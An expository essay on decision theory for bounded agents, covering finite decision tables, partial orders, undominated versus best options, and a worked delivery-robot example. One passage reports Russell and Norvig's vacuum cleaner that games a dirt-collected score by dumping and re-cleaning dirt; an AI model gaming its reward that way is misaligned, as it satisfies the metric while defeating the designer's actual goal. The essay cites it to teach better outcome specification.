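# Choosing by finite table and partial order: decision theory for bounded agents without utility functions

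## Percepts, actions and rankings with gaps

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and values. Most of it rests on expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each action, the agent averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the action with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats this as the orthodox view and summarizes it as the maxim that, under uncertainty, one should prefer the option with the greatest expected value.

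If an agent can distinguish only finitely many inputs and has only finitely many actions, a finite table can describe all its behaviour, with one row for each input and one action in each row. Judging such a table requires a ranking of the outcomes it leads to. The ranking need not be based on numbers and may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The parts of this approach come from artificial intelligence textbooks, the economics of choice and philosophers' work on preference, and these literatures sometimes use different words for the same things. No single founding text appears to set out the whole approach.

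### Percepts, actions and tables

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. A *percept* is one of the finitely many inputs that an agent can tell apart at a given moment. A *history* is the sequence of percepts and actions so far. An agent can respond only to what it has perceived, so a full list of its responses describes more or less all of its behaviour.

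Russell and Norvig's own illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its sensors report which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, which makes four percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One possible table has it move right when it is in A and A is clean, move left when it is in B and B is clean, and suck when its square is dirty. Changing any entry defines a different agent, and Russell and Norvig go on to ask what the right way to fill out the table is.

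A *decision table* is a function that assigns one action to each percept or, for an agent with a memory, to each history. If P is the set of percepts and A the set of actions, a table over percepts is a function f: P → A. With n percepts and m actions, there are mⁿ such tables, because each of the n rows can independently hold any of the m actions. The vacuum cleaner, with four percepts and four actions, has 4⁴ = 256 possible tables.

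Much of the literature uses "deterministic policy" for what is here called a decision table. The policy is deterministic in that the same percept (or history) always leads to the same action, which rules out an agent that tosses a coin. Many decision theorists also use "decision table" for something else. In the University of Toronto lecture notes *2534 Lecture 2*, for instance, the rows are actions, the columns are possible states of the world, and the entries are values. Here the rows are percepts, the entries are actions, and the table contains no values.

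A decision table describes an agent's external behaviour. Russell and Norvig distinguish between the mapping from percepts to actions, a mathematical object, and the program that produces it in a physical machine. The vacuum cleaner's program needs only three lines of code: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, go right; otherwise, go left. An agent's behaviour can therefore fit a table even if the agent has no table stored in it.

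### A delivery robot and its eight tables

We judge a table by the outcomes it leads to. Poole and Mackworth, in *Preferences and Utility*, a section of another artificial intelligence textbook, define outcomes as whatever the agent has preferences over, and assume that there are finitely many. This leaves the modeller to decide what belongs in the description of an outcome, which is easy to get wrong. Russell and Norvig imagine a designer who scores the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. The machine can then score well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. They recommend scoring the state of the floor instead. More generally, designers should describe outcomes by what they want from the world, not by how they think the agent ought to behave.

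The running example from here on is an invented delivery robot. On each trip it comes to a corridor, and its camera returns one of three percepts: "clear", "crates" or "puddle". Each is equally likely. The robot can then go straight on or take a detour. An outcome is a pair of numbers, the minutes by which the delivery is late and the number of items that arrive broken, so that (5, 2) means five minutes late with two items broken. Percept and action together settle the outcome:

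| Percept | Straight | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Crates | (5, 2) | (15, 0) |
| Puddle | (5, 1) | (25, 0) |

Three percepts and two actions give 2³ = 8 decision tables. Each table has a three-letter name that lists its actions for clear, crates and puddle, in that order, with S for straight and D for detour. For example, a robot with the table SDS goes straight when the corridor is clear, detours around crates and drives straight through a puddle.

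| Table | If clear | If crates | If puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | (0, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) |
| SSD | (0, 0) | (5, 2) | (25, 0) |
| SDS | (0, 0) | (15, 0) | (5, 1) |
| SDD | (0, 0) | (15, 0) | (25, 0) |
| DSS | (10, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) |
| DSD | (10, 0) | (5, 2) | (25, 0) |
| DDS | (10, 0) | (15, 0) | (5, 1) |
| DDD | (10, 0) | (15, 0) | (25, 0) |

Before the camera returns anything, choosing a table amounts to choosing a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. SDS is the lottery that gives (0, 0), (15, 0) and (5, 1) a probability of one third each.

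### At least as good as

The robot's owner ranks outcomes by a simple rule: one outcome is at least as good as another if it is no worse on both counts. In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as", (m, b) ≽ (m′, b′) exactly when m ≤ m′ and b ≤ b′. Logicians usually take this one relation as basic and define the others from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* does:

- X is *strictly better* than Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The outcome (5, 1) is strictly better than (5, 2), being just as late with one item fewer broken.
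- X and Y are *equally good*, and the agent is *indifferent* between them, when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold. For an owner who cared only about lateness, (5, 1) and (5, 2) would be equally good.
- X and Y are *incomparable* when neither holds. The outcome (10, 0) is later than (5, 1), while (5, 1) includes a broken item, so the owner's rule does not rank them.

A relation of this kind is a *preorder* if it is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z). The owner's rule is a preorder because "no more than" is reflexive and transitive for both minutes and items. For instance, (0, 0) ≽ (5, 1) and (5, 1) ≽ (5, 2), so (0, 0) ≽ (5, 2). A *partial order* is a preorder in which two different things are never equally good. The owner's rule is also a partial order, since two outcomes that are each no worse than the other on both counts must be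 the same pair of numbers. Ranking by lateness alone gives a preorder that is not a partial order, because it ranks (5, 1) and (5, 2) as equally good. Writers often use "partial order" loosely for any ranking with gaps.

*Completeness* is the requirement that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Ranking by lateness alone is complete, but the owner's rule is not, because it ranks neither (10, 0) nor (5, 1) as at least as good as the other.

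The transitivity of human preferences can be disputed. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each later one with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each pair of neighbours equally good but still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. The robot's owner avoids this problem by comparing exact counts of minutes and items.

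Incomparability is different from a tie, and confusing the two leads to errors later on. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook on rational choice, Schwarz asks whether the reader would rather lose the ability to hear or the ability to walk. Many people have no clear preference even after long thought. If they valued the two losses exactly equally, a £10 bonus for losing their hearing would make them prefer that option. For most people, it presumably wouldn't. The same is true of the robot's outcomes. (4, 1) is strictly better than (5, 1), but both are incomparable with (10, 0).

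Schwarz also sets an exercise that shows the formal problem with this confusion. Declaring X and Y equally good whenever neither is strictly better makes the ranking complete but breaks transitivity. Under this rule, (4, 1) is equal to (10, 0), and (10, 0) is equal to (5, 1). By transitivity, (4, 1) and (5, 1) should then be equal, but (4, 1) is strictly better.

### Where the gaps come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts gaps in a ranking by how one could close them. Some have exactly one resolution, which the agent has not yet found for lack of knowledge or reflection. For example, the robot's owner may have a figure in the accounts for what a broken item costs. Other gaps have several possible resolutions, and nothing settles in advance which one the agent would reach, as when the owner is ready to adopt any of several figures. Others have no resolution,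 because the agent cannot compare the advantages of the two sides on a common scale. This could happen if the broken items were someone's keepsakes and the owner would accept no figure for them.

The economist Amartya Sen argues that gaps of the last sort can result from careful reasoning. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist acts. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf may think the matter through fully and conclude that neither prevention is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive", to distinguish it from the "tentative" kind that more information or time might remove. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs, such as the loss of Nineveh against the loss of the whole of Syria.

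Sen distinguishes this from the lack of a common unit of measurement, which he considers a much overhyped problem. Somebody who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, though no unit measures both. In the robot example, minutes and broken items also have no natural common unit, yet (0, 0) is plainly better than (5, 2). The owner's rule leaves a gap only when one outcome is later and the other has more broken items.

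### Best and undominated

When a ranking has gaps, "choose the best option" is ambiguous. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every available option. It is *undominated* if no available option is strictly better. (Mathematicians call these options greatest and maximal elements, and Sen calls them optimal and maximal.) Suppose the available outcomes are (5, 1), (10, 0) and (15, 0). (15, 0) is dominated because (10, 0) is strictly better. The other two are undominated, but neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other. If (0, 0) also becomes available, it is best, because it is at least as good as every other outcome.

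A best option is always undominated, because if some available Y were strictly better than X, then X ≽ Y would be false and X would not be best. The converse requires a complete ranking. If X is undominated, no available Y is strictly better than X, and completeness then implies that X ≽ Y for every available Y, so X is best. A theorist who assumes completeness can therefore use "best" and "undominated" interchangeably, which may be why, as Sen complains, writers on ethics so often overlook the distinction.

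### Utility functions

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and used it to explain preference. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity. Later theorists, above all Frank Ramsey and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, instead took preferences as basic and used numbers to represent them.

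A ranking of a finite set of options is complete and transitive if and only if there is a function u with u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. Anyone who accepts completeness therefore gives up nothing by working with numbers. A ranking with incomparable pairs cannot be matched exactly, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. Numbers can still be consistent with such a ranking, but they will also rank the pairs that it leaves open. Suppose the robot's owner counts each broken item as ten minutes of delay. Then (5, 1) totals 15 minutes and (10, 0) totals 10, so (10, 0) ranks higher. At three minutes per item the totals are 8 and 10, so (5, 1) ranks higher. Both rates agree with every comparison in the owner's original rule.

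Theorists like to begin with a utility function partly because it settles such conflicts. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi whose goals include both speed and safety. When it cannot fully achieve both, the utility function sets the trade-off. A utility function also helps under uncertainty, because an agent can weight utilities by probabilities and compare the averages, provided that its preferences over lotteries satisfy some further axioms. But an agent can act well without containing a utility function. Russell and Norvig point to the small vacuum program above, which represents no utilities. The designer's scoring rule, which is not part of the program, awards a point for each clean square at each moment, and under that rule the program does at least as well in expectation as any alternative.

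Completeness is therefore the assumption that matters most. Poole and Mackworth defend it by arguing that an agent has to do something, and in doing it prefers one outcome to the other, explicitly or implicitly. This argument works if "preference" just means what the agent picks. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference as a judgement that helps to explain what the agent picks. An agent can pick without having reached such a judgement. According to the entry, it is doubtful, for example, that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, also starts from the fact that choice is often inescapable, but concludes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished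 judging.

Many theorists make a weaker demand, that one could fill any gaps in an agent's preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The encyclopedia traces this demand to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The owner's ranking of outcomes meets the transitivity part of it, because counting each broken item as any fixed, positive number of minutes makes the ranking complete and transitive. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume an agent can compare every pair of alternatives.

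## Why a finite table is enough in principle

A decision table can easily describe the vacuum cleaner, whose action depends only on its current percept. It is less obvious that a table can describe a program that learns, plans ahead or keeps records of what it has seen. The argument that it can has four steps:

1. The agent's sensors can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so there are finitely many percepts.
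2. The agent acts at separate moments, and its lifetime contains a limited number of them, so there are finitely many histories.
3. The agent's program is deterministic. Whatever it computes or remembers, it returns one action for each history.
4. In principle, someone could therefore list every history next to the action that the program returns for it. This list is a decision table, and an agent that followed it would behave exactly as the program does.

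Making the list requires no knowledge of the program's code. Russell and Norvig explain in *Intelligent Agents* that an experimenter could try every possible sequence of percepts and record the agent's response to each.

The argument also covers slow programs. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* allows a table entry to be a "null action", meaning that the agent does nothing at that moment, for example because its program is still working. A program that never reaches a decision has null actions in all its rows. The table therefore depends on the machine as well as the program. On a faster computer, the same chess program may make a move at a moment when it would still be calculating on a slower one.

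A history contains both percepts and actions, but each row of the table needs to list only the percepts, because the program is deterministic and the percepts so far determine the actions so far. With n possible percepts and a lifetime of T moments, the table has n + n² + … + nᵀ rows. That number is finite, though usually far too large for anyone to write the table out.

### A robot with one bit of memory

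Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips and its program can store one bit. The bit starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 once the camera has returned "crates". The robot goes straight when the corridor is clear and detours around crates. At a puddle, it goes straight if the bit is 0 and takes the detour if the bit is 1. (Perhaps crates are a sign of building work, and the owner worries that a puddle could then hide a hole.) Running the program on every possible sequence of percepts gives twelve rows:

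| First percept | Second percept | Bit at start of trip | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 0 | Straight |
| Crates | – | 0 | Detour |
| Puddle | – | 0 | Straight |
| Clear | Clear | 0 | Straight |
| Clear | Crates | 0 | Detour |
| Clear | Puddle | 0 | Straight |
| Crates | Clear | 1 | Straight |
| Crates | Crates | 1 | Detour |
| Crates | Puddle | 1 | Detour |
| Puddle | Clear | 0 | Straight |
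| Puddle | Crates | 0 | Detour |
| Puddle | Puddle | 0 | Straight |

The percepts determine the bit, so we can delete the third column without losing information. The remaining columns form a decision table over histories that produces the same behaviour as the program. A table over single percepts could not reproduce this behaviour, because the robot goes straight through a puddle in three rows and detours around it in another. An agent following the twelve-row table would still need some memory, since it has to know the first percept to find its row on the second trip.

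With two possible actions in each of twelve rows, there are 2¹² = 4,096 such tables. Programmers could write infinitely many programs for this robot, but over two trips each program, however sophisticated, would behave like one of those tables.

Poole and Mackworth count in a similar way in *Policies*, another section of their textbook. In one example, an agent either hears a report or doesn't, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire brigade. There are four possible rules for checking. The rule for calling can depend on the report, on whether the agent checked and on whether it saw smoke, which makes eight combinations and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. There are therefore 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies. Some of these produce the same behavior, because a policy of never checking still has entries for what to do after a check, and the agent never uses them.

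### Continuous sensors

Many physical quantities vary smoothly, which seems to conflict with the assumption of finitely many percepts. Suppose the robot has a moisture probe whose reading can be any real number between 0 and 1. If the robot makes only one trip, two rows are enough, one for the readings at which it goes straight and one for the readings at which it takes the detour. But if it goes straight on a second trip only when the floor is drier than it was on the first, every first reading leads to a different set of responses to the second, and no finite table can match them all.

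The difficulty arises because the robot carries an exact real number from one trip to the next, which no computer can do. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, observe that all the agents we build run on computers with finite capacity and so cannot manipulate numbers of infinite precision. If the probe rounds its readings to 256 levels, the two-trip table has 256 + 256² = 65,792 rows. This table reproduces the program exactly, including its inability to distinguish readings that round to the same level. Similarly, Russell and Norvig point out that a digital camera's input is strictly discrete, though people usually treat it as continuous.

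Time must also be divided into steps, because if a percept could arrive at any instant, even one minute would allow infinitely many histories. A computer's clock does this. The argument does not cover an analogue device that rounds neither its readings nor its timing, and a finite table might only approximate such a device's behaviour.

### Unlimited lifetimes

The argument also assumes a limit on the agent's lifetime. The limit can be any number of moments that the agent will not outlive, since extra rows in the table will go unused. Without a limit, the list of histories is infinite.

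There is still a finite description if the agent's memory is finite. Abel and colleagues define a *bounded agent* as one with a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state and a policy for choosing an action from the state. The update uses only the previous state, the last action and the newest percept, so the agent never has to store its whole history. Applied to the robot with one bit of memory, the same idea gives six rows:

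| Percept | Stored bit | Action | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | Straight | 0 |
| Clear | 1 | Straight | 1 |
| Crates | 0 | Detour | 1 |
| Crates | 1 | Detour | 1 |
| Puddle | 0 | Straight | 0 |
| Puddle | 1 | Detour | 1 |

These rows cover any number of trips, but the table now describes part of the robot's interior as well as its behaviour. If we treat the stored bit as an additional percept, the first three columns become an ordinary decision table over six percepts. More generally, n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, so a table of this kind has at most 2ⁿ rows for each percept. According to Abel and colleagues, their definition fits every bounded agent that has no access to random bits. Their examples include DQN and MuZero, two programs that learned to play games.

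A finite table can't represent every agent that can be defined mathematically. Suppose a robot goes straight only if "clear" has come up more often than "crates" over its whole life. This rule is a well-defined function from histories to actions, but the robot would have to track a difference that can grow without limit, and no fixed number of bits can do that forever. For unlimited lifetimes, then, the finite table depends on the agent having finite memory as well as finite sets of percepts and actions.

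### Programs that toss coins

Some programs act at random. Russell and Norvig mention that this can help in competitive settings, where an opponent could exploit a predictable agent. To tabulate such a program, an experimenter would have to try each history many times and estimate how often each action follows. The rows would then contain probabilities, and Abel and colleagues accordingly define an agent in general as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions.

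Such a table still has finitely many rows if the agent's lifetime is limited, but there are now infinitely many possible tables. Even with one percept and two actions, the probability of going straight can be any number from 0 to 1. An infinite set of tables may have no undominated table to choose, whereas a finite set always has one because a sequence of strictly better tables must eventually end.

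The rows must also list the agent's past actions, because the percepts no longer determine them. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before its first trip and lets the result decide what it does at every puddle. If it meets a puddle on the first trip, it goes straight with probability one half, and if it meets another on the second trip, it does the same thing again. A table can reproduce this only if it has separate rows for "puddle, straight, puddle" and "puddle, detour, puddle".

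In practice, a program that uses random numbers draws a limited number of random bits at each step. If we count those bits as part of the percept, the program is deterministic and the original argument applies. For example, a robot that draws one random bit per trip has six percepts instead of three. Many programs don't need this adjustment, because they calculate their "random" numbers from a stored starting value and are deterministic once that value is fixed.

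### Hibbard's case for finite definitions

Bill Hibbard goes further in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* and recommends keeping infinite sets out of the definitions of agents and their environments. He starts from Seth Lloyd's calculation that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information, or 10⁹⁰ excluding gravitational degrees of freedom. An environment with a finite information capacity has finitely many possible states, so Hibbard thinks it is reasonable to limit the length of histories, use finite sets of actions and observations, and restrict probabilities and utilities to finitely many values. There are then finitely many possible histories, policies, utility functions and agent programs.

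The capacity grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, chooses a larger limit of 10¹²⁴ bits, which he calculates will remain valid for a trillion years. He adds that a much larger finite limit would work just as well.

Hibbard wants finite definitions because infinite ones create mathematical problems that a real agent need not face. The best known is the halting problem, which is that no method can determine, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it will ever stop. The problem can be solved for programs with finite memory, because a deterministic program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. Finiteness also simplifies logic, because a statement about "every history" is equivalent to a very long but finite list of statements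 about particular histories, joined by "and". Hibbard concludes that a theory of these finite objects can be consistent and complete, and that a procedure exists to decide any question in it.

Hibbard also uses a table to prove that a search is finite. His agent looks for the program that best explains its history, balancing how well the program fits against how short it is. A program of length n scores 2⁻ⁿ multiplied by the probability that it would produce the observations in the history. One candidate stores the observations in a table and outputs them in order. It fits perfectly, so if it is m bits long, it scores 2⁻ᵐ. Any longer program must score less, however well it fits, so the agent only has to examine the finitely many programs of m bits or fewer. Hibbard acknowledges that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history, so the method is impractical.

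A finite decision table is enough for any agent with finite sensors, a finite set of actions and a limited lifetime, even if the rest of the universe is infinite. The physical argument that the universe is finite is useful mainly as a reply to somebody who doubts that any real agent meets those conditions. It doesn't show that an agent could compute anything useful in time. Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the environment and limits on memory and speed more serious problems.

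His agents do maximize utility, and he argues that incomplete or intransitive preferences don't support the choice of a most preferred outcome. That claim is too strong if he means they never do. The delivery robot's owner has an incomplete ranking, but (0, 0) is still best whenever it is available. The number of possible tables is finite whether or not the ranking of them is complete.

### Behaviour, mechanism and the right behaviour

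The four-step argument shows that a table can reproduce an agent's behaviour, but not that a physical agent could work by looking up its actions in one. It also does not establish which behaviour is right.

An agent can be programmed to choose its actions from a table. *Intelligent Agents* includes a short program that adds each new percept to a stored sequence, looks up that sequence in a table and returns the action listed there. For most agents, the table would be too large for any machine to store. A table is feasible for simple agents, and some researchers deliberately design agents that work in roughly this way.

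Broda and Hogger, in *Designing Effective Policies for Minimal Agents*, study agents whose program is a set of rules of the form "perception → action". The perceptions are mutually exclusive, so exactly one rule applies at a time, and the agent continues with its action until its perception changes. Such an agent needs very little hardware. They give the example of a personal device for managing diabetes. Its designers could build in a theory of how glucose levels and insulin interact and have the device reason from it, or they could work out in advance the most effective response to each reading and install only those rules.

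These rules don't state the agent's goal. In an earlier version of the work, Broda and Hogger (2006) contrast their agents with those of Nils Nilsson, whose rules include an explicit test for the goal and are ordered to lead towards it. Their own policies have no rule specifically associated with a goal. They call such a policy "implicitly goal-oriented" because the designer chose it with a goal in mind.

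To choose a policy, Broda and Hogger draw a graph in which each node combines a state of the world with what the agent perceives of it, which may be only part of that state. Arrows show where each action could lead. Adopting a policy means keeping only the arrows for the action it assigns to each perception. The designer attaches probabilities and rewards to those arrows and calculates the policy's value, giving less weight to later rewards. For small problems, they can compute a policy guaranteed to have the highest value. The designer does all of this outside the agent, and with different rewards could install different rules in the same device.

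*Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides to accompany Russell and Norvig's textbook, gives a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) as an example of an agent that can be entirely rational without representing or manipulating utilities and probabilities. The table is small compared with what most games would need. It has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because the best move depends only on the current board, and each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks.

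Whoever fills in the table still needs to rank the results, but "win, then draw, then loss" is enough. A move is perfect if it secures the best result that the player can guarantee against any opponent, and this doesn't depend on whether a win is worth twice as much as a draw or a hundred times as much. A parent who wants a young child to win ranks the results differently, so many of the entries should change. The parent cannot learn this from the table, because it does not record the ranking used to fill it in.

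## Filling one row: choosing an action by a partial order

Each row of a decision table needs one action. For the delivery robot, the percept determines the outcome of each action, so filling a row means choosing from a short list of outcomes. The owner's rule doesn't rank every pair of outcomes, but a row with finitely many possible actions still has a defensible entry, because at least one of those actions is undominated.

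### Why an undominated option exists

Given a finite, non-empty set of options and a preorder on it, we can start at any option and keep moving to a strictly better one until none is available. The option where this walk stops is undominated by definition, so we only need to prove that the walk stops.

Strict betterness is transitive in a preorder. Suppose X is strictly better than Y, and Y is strictly better than Z. Then X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y would give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y is strictly better than Z. Each option on the walk is therefore strictly better than all the earlier ones, so the walk never returns to an option, since no option is strictly better than itself. With n options, it ends after at most n − 1 moves.

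The walk would end even without transitivity, as long as strict preference contained no cycles. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, state that every finite, non-empty set has an undominated member if and only if there are no such cycles. For example, if X is better than Y, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, then the set of all three has no undominated member. *Feasibility/Desirability Games for Normal Form Games, Choice Models and Evolutionary Games* (2009) describes the case without cycles using arrows that point to better options. A finite diagram without cycles always has a "sink", an option that no arrow leaves.

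The coffee drinker from the first section has a ranking of this kind. Suppose the drinker can taste a difference of fifty grains of sugar but nothing smaller. The ranking isn't transitive, but each strict preference is for less sugar, so it has no cycles. Of the thousand cups, the fifty with 0 to 49 grains are undominated.

Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive, but that avoiding strict cycles is not enough. They should also satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of "at least as good as" comparisons in which at least one comparison is strict. The coffee drinker violates this condition because neighbouring cups in the chain are equally good, but the first and last are not. Bradley proposes a different choice rule, "Strong Maximality", and shows that the condition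 is necessary and sufficient for the rule to leave at least one option to choose. Any preorder satisfies the condition, so the robot's owner need not decide whether rationality requires it.

### When there is a best option

A best option is at least as good as every other option, and the walk doesn't guarantee finding one. In a finite set with a preorder, a best option exists exactly when all the undominated options are equally good. Suppose they are, and let U be one of them. A walk from any dominated option ends at an undominated option that is strictly better than it. That undominated option is only as good as U, so U is at least as good as every option. Conversely, suppose B is best and U is any undominated option. Then B ≽ U, and since B isn't strictly better than U, U ≽ B. Every undominated option is therefore as good as B, so they are all equally good.

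In a partial order, different options are never equally good, so a finite set has a best option exactly when it has only one undominated option. For the robot, this gives:

| Percept | Straight | Detour | Undominated actions | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | Straight | Straight |
| Crates | (5, 2) | (15, 0) | Both | None |
| Puddle | (5, 1) | (25, 0) | Both | None |

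The ranking settles the first row and leaves the other two open. Four of the eight tables remain: SSS, SSD, SDS and SDD.

### How many comparisons it takes

A row with two actions needs one comparison. When there are more actions, the walk finds one undominated option, but a designer may want to see all of them. Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007), in *Sorting and Selection in Posets*, give a simple procedure. (They look for the lowest items in a ranking, so the version here turns the ranking upside down.) Keep a list of candidates, which starts empty, and take the options one at a time:

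1. Compare the new option with the candidates on the list.
2. If some candidate is strictly better, discard the new option.
3. Otherwise, remove every candidate that the new option strictly beats, and add the new option to the list.

Suppose that the robot had six ways past the crates instead of two.

| New option | Comparisons | Candidates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (15, 1) | 0 | (15, 1) |
| (5, 2) | 1 | (15, 1), (5, 2) |
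| (10, 1) | 2 | (5, 2), (10, 1) |
| (15, 0) | 2 | (5, 2), (10, 1), (15, 0) |
| (20, 0) | 3 | (5, 2), (10, 1), (15, 0) |
| (5, 3) | 1 | (5, 2), (10, 1), (15, 0) |

The procedure takes nine comparisons, while checking every pair would take fifteen. The last option needs only one because (5, 2) beats it immediately.

This procedure needs transitivity. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the ranking doesn't compare A and C. If the options arrive in the order B, A, C, then A eliminates B, and C survives because B, the only option better than C, is already gone. A preorder is transitive, so A would be better than C and would eliminate it.

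The number of comparisons depends on the *width* of the ranking, which is the size of the largest set of options in which none is strictly better than another. If the width is w, the list never holds more than w candidates, so n options need at most wn comparisons. For 1,000 options and a width of three, that is at most 3,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500. If hardly any options are comparable, the width is close to n and the procedure saves little.

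Daskalakis and colleagues also show that shuffling the options reduces the expected number of comparisons. If the options arrive in random order, most after the first few are dominated. Comparing a dominated option with the candidates in random order takes at most (w + 1)/2 comparisons on average to find one that beats it. The expected total is therefore about (w + 1)n/2, or roughly 2,017 in the example.

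Fan, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets* that no randomized method that always returns the right answer can do much better. They consider n options scattered at random over w chains, where options in different chains are incomparable. Each dominated option must lose at least one comparison, which takes about n comparisons. Showing that the chains are separate takes about (w − 1)n/2 more. For 1,000 options and a width of three, they prove that any such method needs at least an average of just over 1,995 comparisons on the least favourable ranking.

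### Infinite sets and the Number Choosing Game

If a set is infinite, the walk may never end. *The Number Choosing Game* (casebash, 2016), a LessWrong forum post, describes a game in which a player names any finite number and receives that much utility. The player is a hypothetical being who can name a number of any length without penalty. Whoever names x could have named x + 1, so every option is dominated.

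*The Number Choosing Game* defines perfect rationality, roughly, as the ability to maximize utility, and concludes that nobody can be perfectly rational in this game, because a more rational player could always name a higher number. The same problem arises when utility is bounded. In a second version of the game, the player may name any number below 100. Here 99.9 beats 99, 99.99 beats 99.9, and there is still no best choice.

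Many readers objected. One commenter, Vaniver, pointed to linear programming, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints. A solver can report an optimum, that no solution exists, or that the problem is unbounded, and for some problems "unbounded" is the correct answer. Vaniver thought that a rational agent should likewise mark the game as unsolvable and move on. Silver_Swift replied that the player would still have to name a number. Another commenter, dxu, thought that the argument begged the question because it equates rationality with maximizing utility and then describes a world with no maximum.

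The commenter gjm made the reply closest to the approach here. One course of action can be more rational than another even if none is the most rational, so we can keep the comparisons and drop the definition. casebash accepted the first point but still thought that "perfect" should mean more rational than any other agent. They agree on how the options rank and that none is best, so their dispute is mostly about the word "perfect". Silver_Swift's point is harder to answer, because under this ranking every number the player could name is a worse choice than some other number.

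A further reply applies the same reasoning to decision theories. It defines a decision theory as a function that takes a world model and a preference ordering and returns a decision. The world model assigns each decision a probability distribution over outcomes, and the preference ordering ranks those distributions. One theory is at least as good as another if its decisions do at least as well for every world model and every ordering. This ranking is partial, because each of two theories may do better than the other on some problems. A best theory exists only if every problem has a best decision, and the Number Choosing Game has none. A bounded agent could still follow a sequence of better and better options and stop partway.

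The game's problem does not arise in a finite decision table. A player who can name only whole numbers of up to three digits has a best option, 999. Some infinite sets avoid the problem too. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) cites Hugo Sonnenschein's theorem that if preferences are continuous and convex, every non-empty, compact and convex set has an undominated member, even if the preferences are intransitive. On a line, such a set is an interval that includes both its endpoints, and neither version of the game gives the player an interval of that kind.

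An infinite set can also have a single undominated option that isn't best. Suppose the player may take a prize instead of naming a number, and the prize is incomparable with every number. The prize is then the only undominated option, but it isn't best, because it isn't better than any number.

### Picking among undominated actions

The rows for crates and puddles still need entries. Sen discusses Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One stack may well have been better, but either was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to choose one without finishing the comparison. The robot's designer can do the same, in at least three ways.

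The simplest method is to consider each row separately and write in any undominated action. No single entry can then be a mistake by the owner's ranking, but the entries may imply inconsistent trade-offs. Suppose the designer picks "straight" for crates and "detour" for puddles, which gives the table SSD. At the crates, the robot accepts two broken items to save ten minutes. At a puddle, it spends an extra twenty minutes to protect one item. No fixed exchange rate between broken items and minutes supports both choices, because the first requires a broken item to count for less than five minutes and the second for more than twenty.

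A fixed priority list avoids this clash. The designer lists all the outcomes in an order that keeps every strict comparison in the owner's ranking, and always picks the action whose outcome is higher on the list. Mathematicians call such a list a *linear extension*, and Daskalakis and colleagues describe a fast way to compute one. The pick is always undominated, since any strictly better outcome would be higher on the list. No such list can produce SSD, because a list that did would have to place (5, 2) above (15, 0) and (25, 0) above (5, 1). The owner's ranking places (15, 0) above (25, 0) and (5, 1) above (5, 2), so the four outcomes would form a cycle.

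The designer can choose from many lists. Sorting by fewest broken items, then by lateness, gives the table SDD. Sorting by lateness first gives SSS. Either list settles comparisons that the owner left open, and someone who sees only the list can't tell which placements came from the owner.

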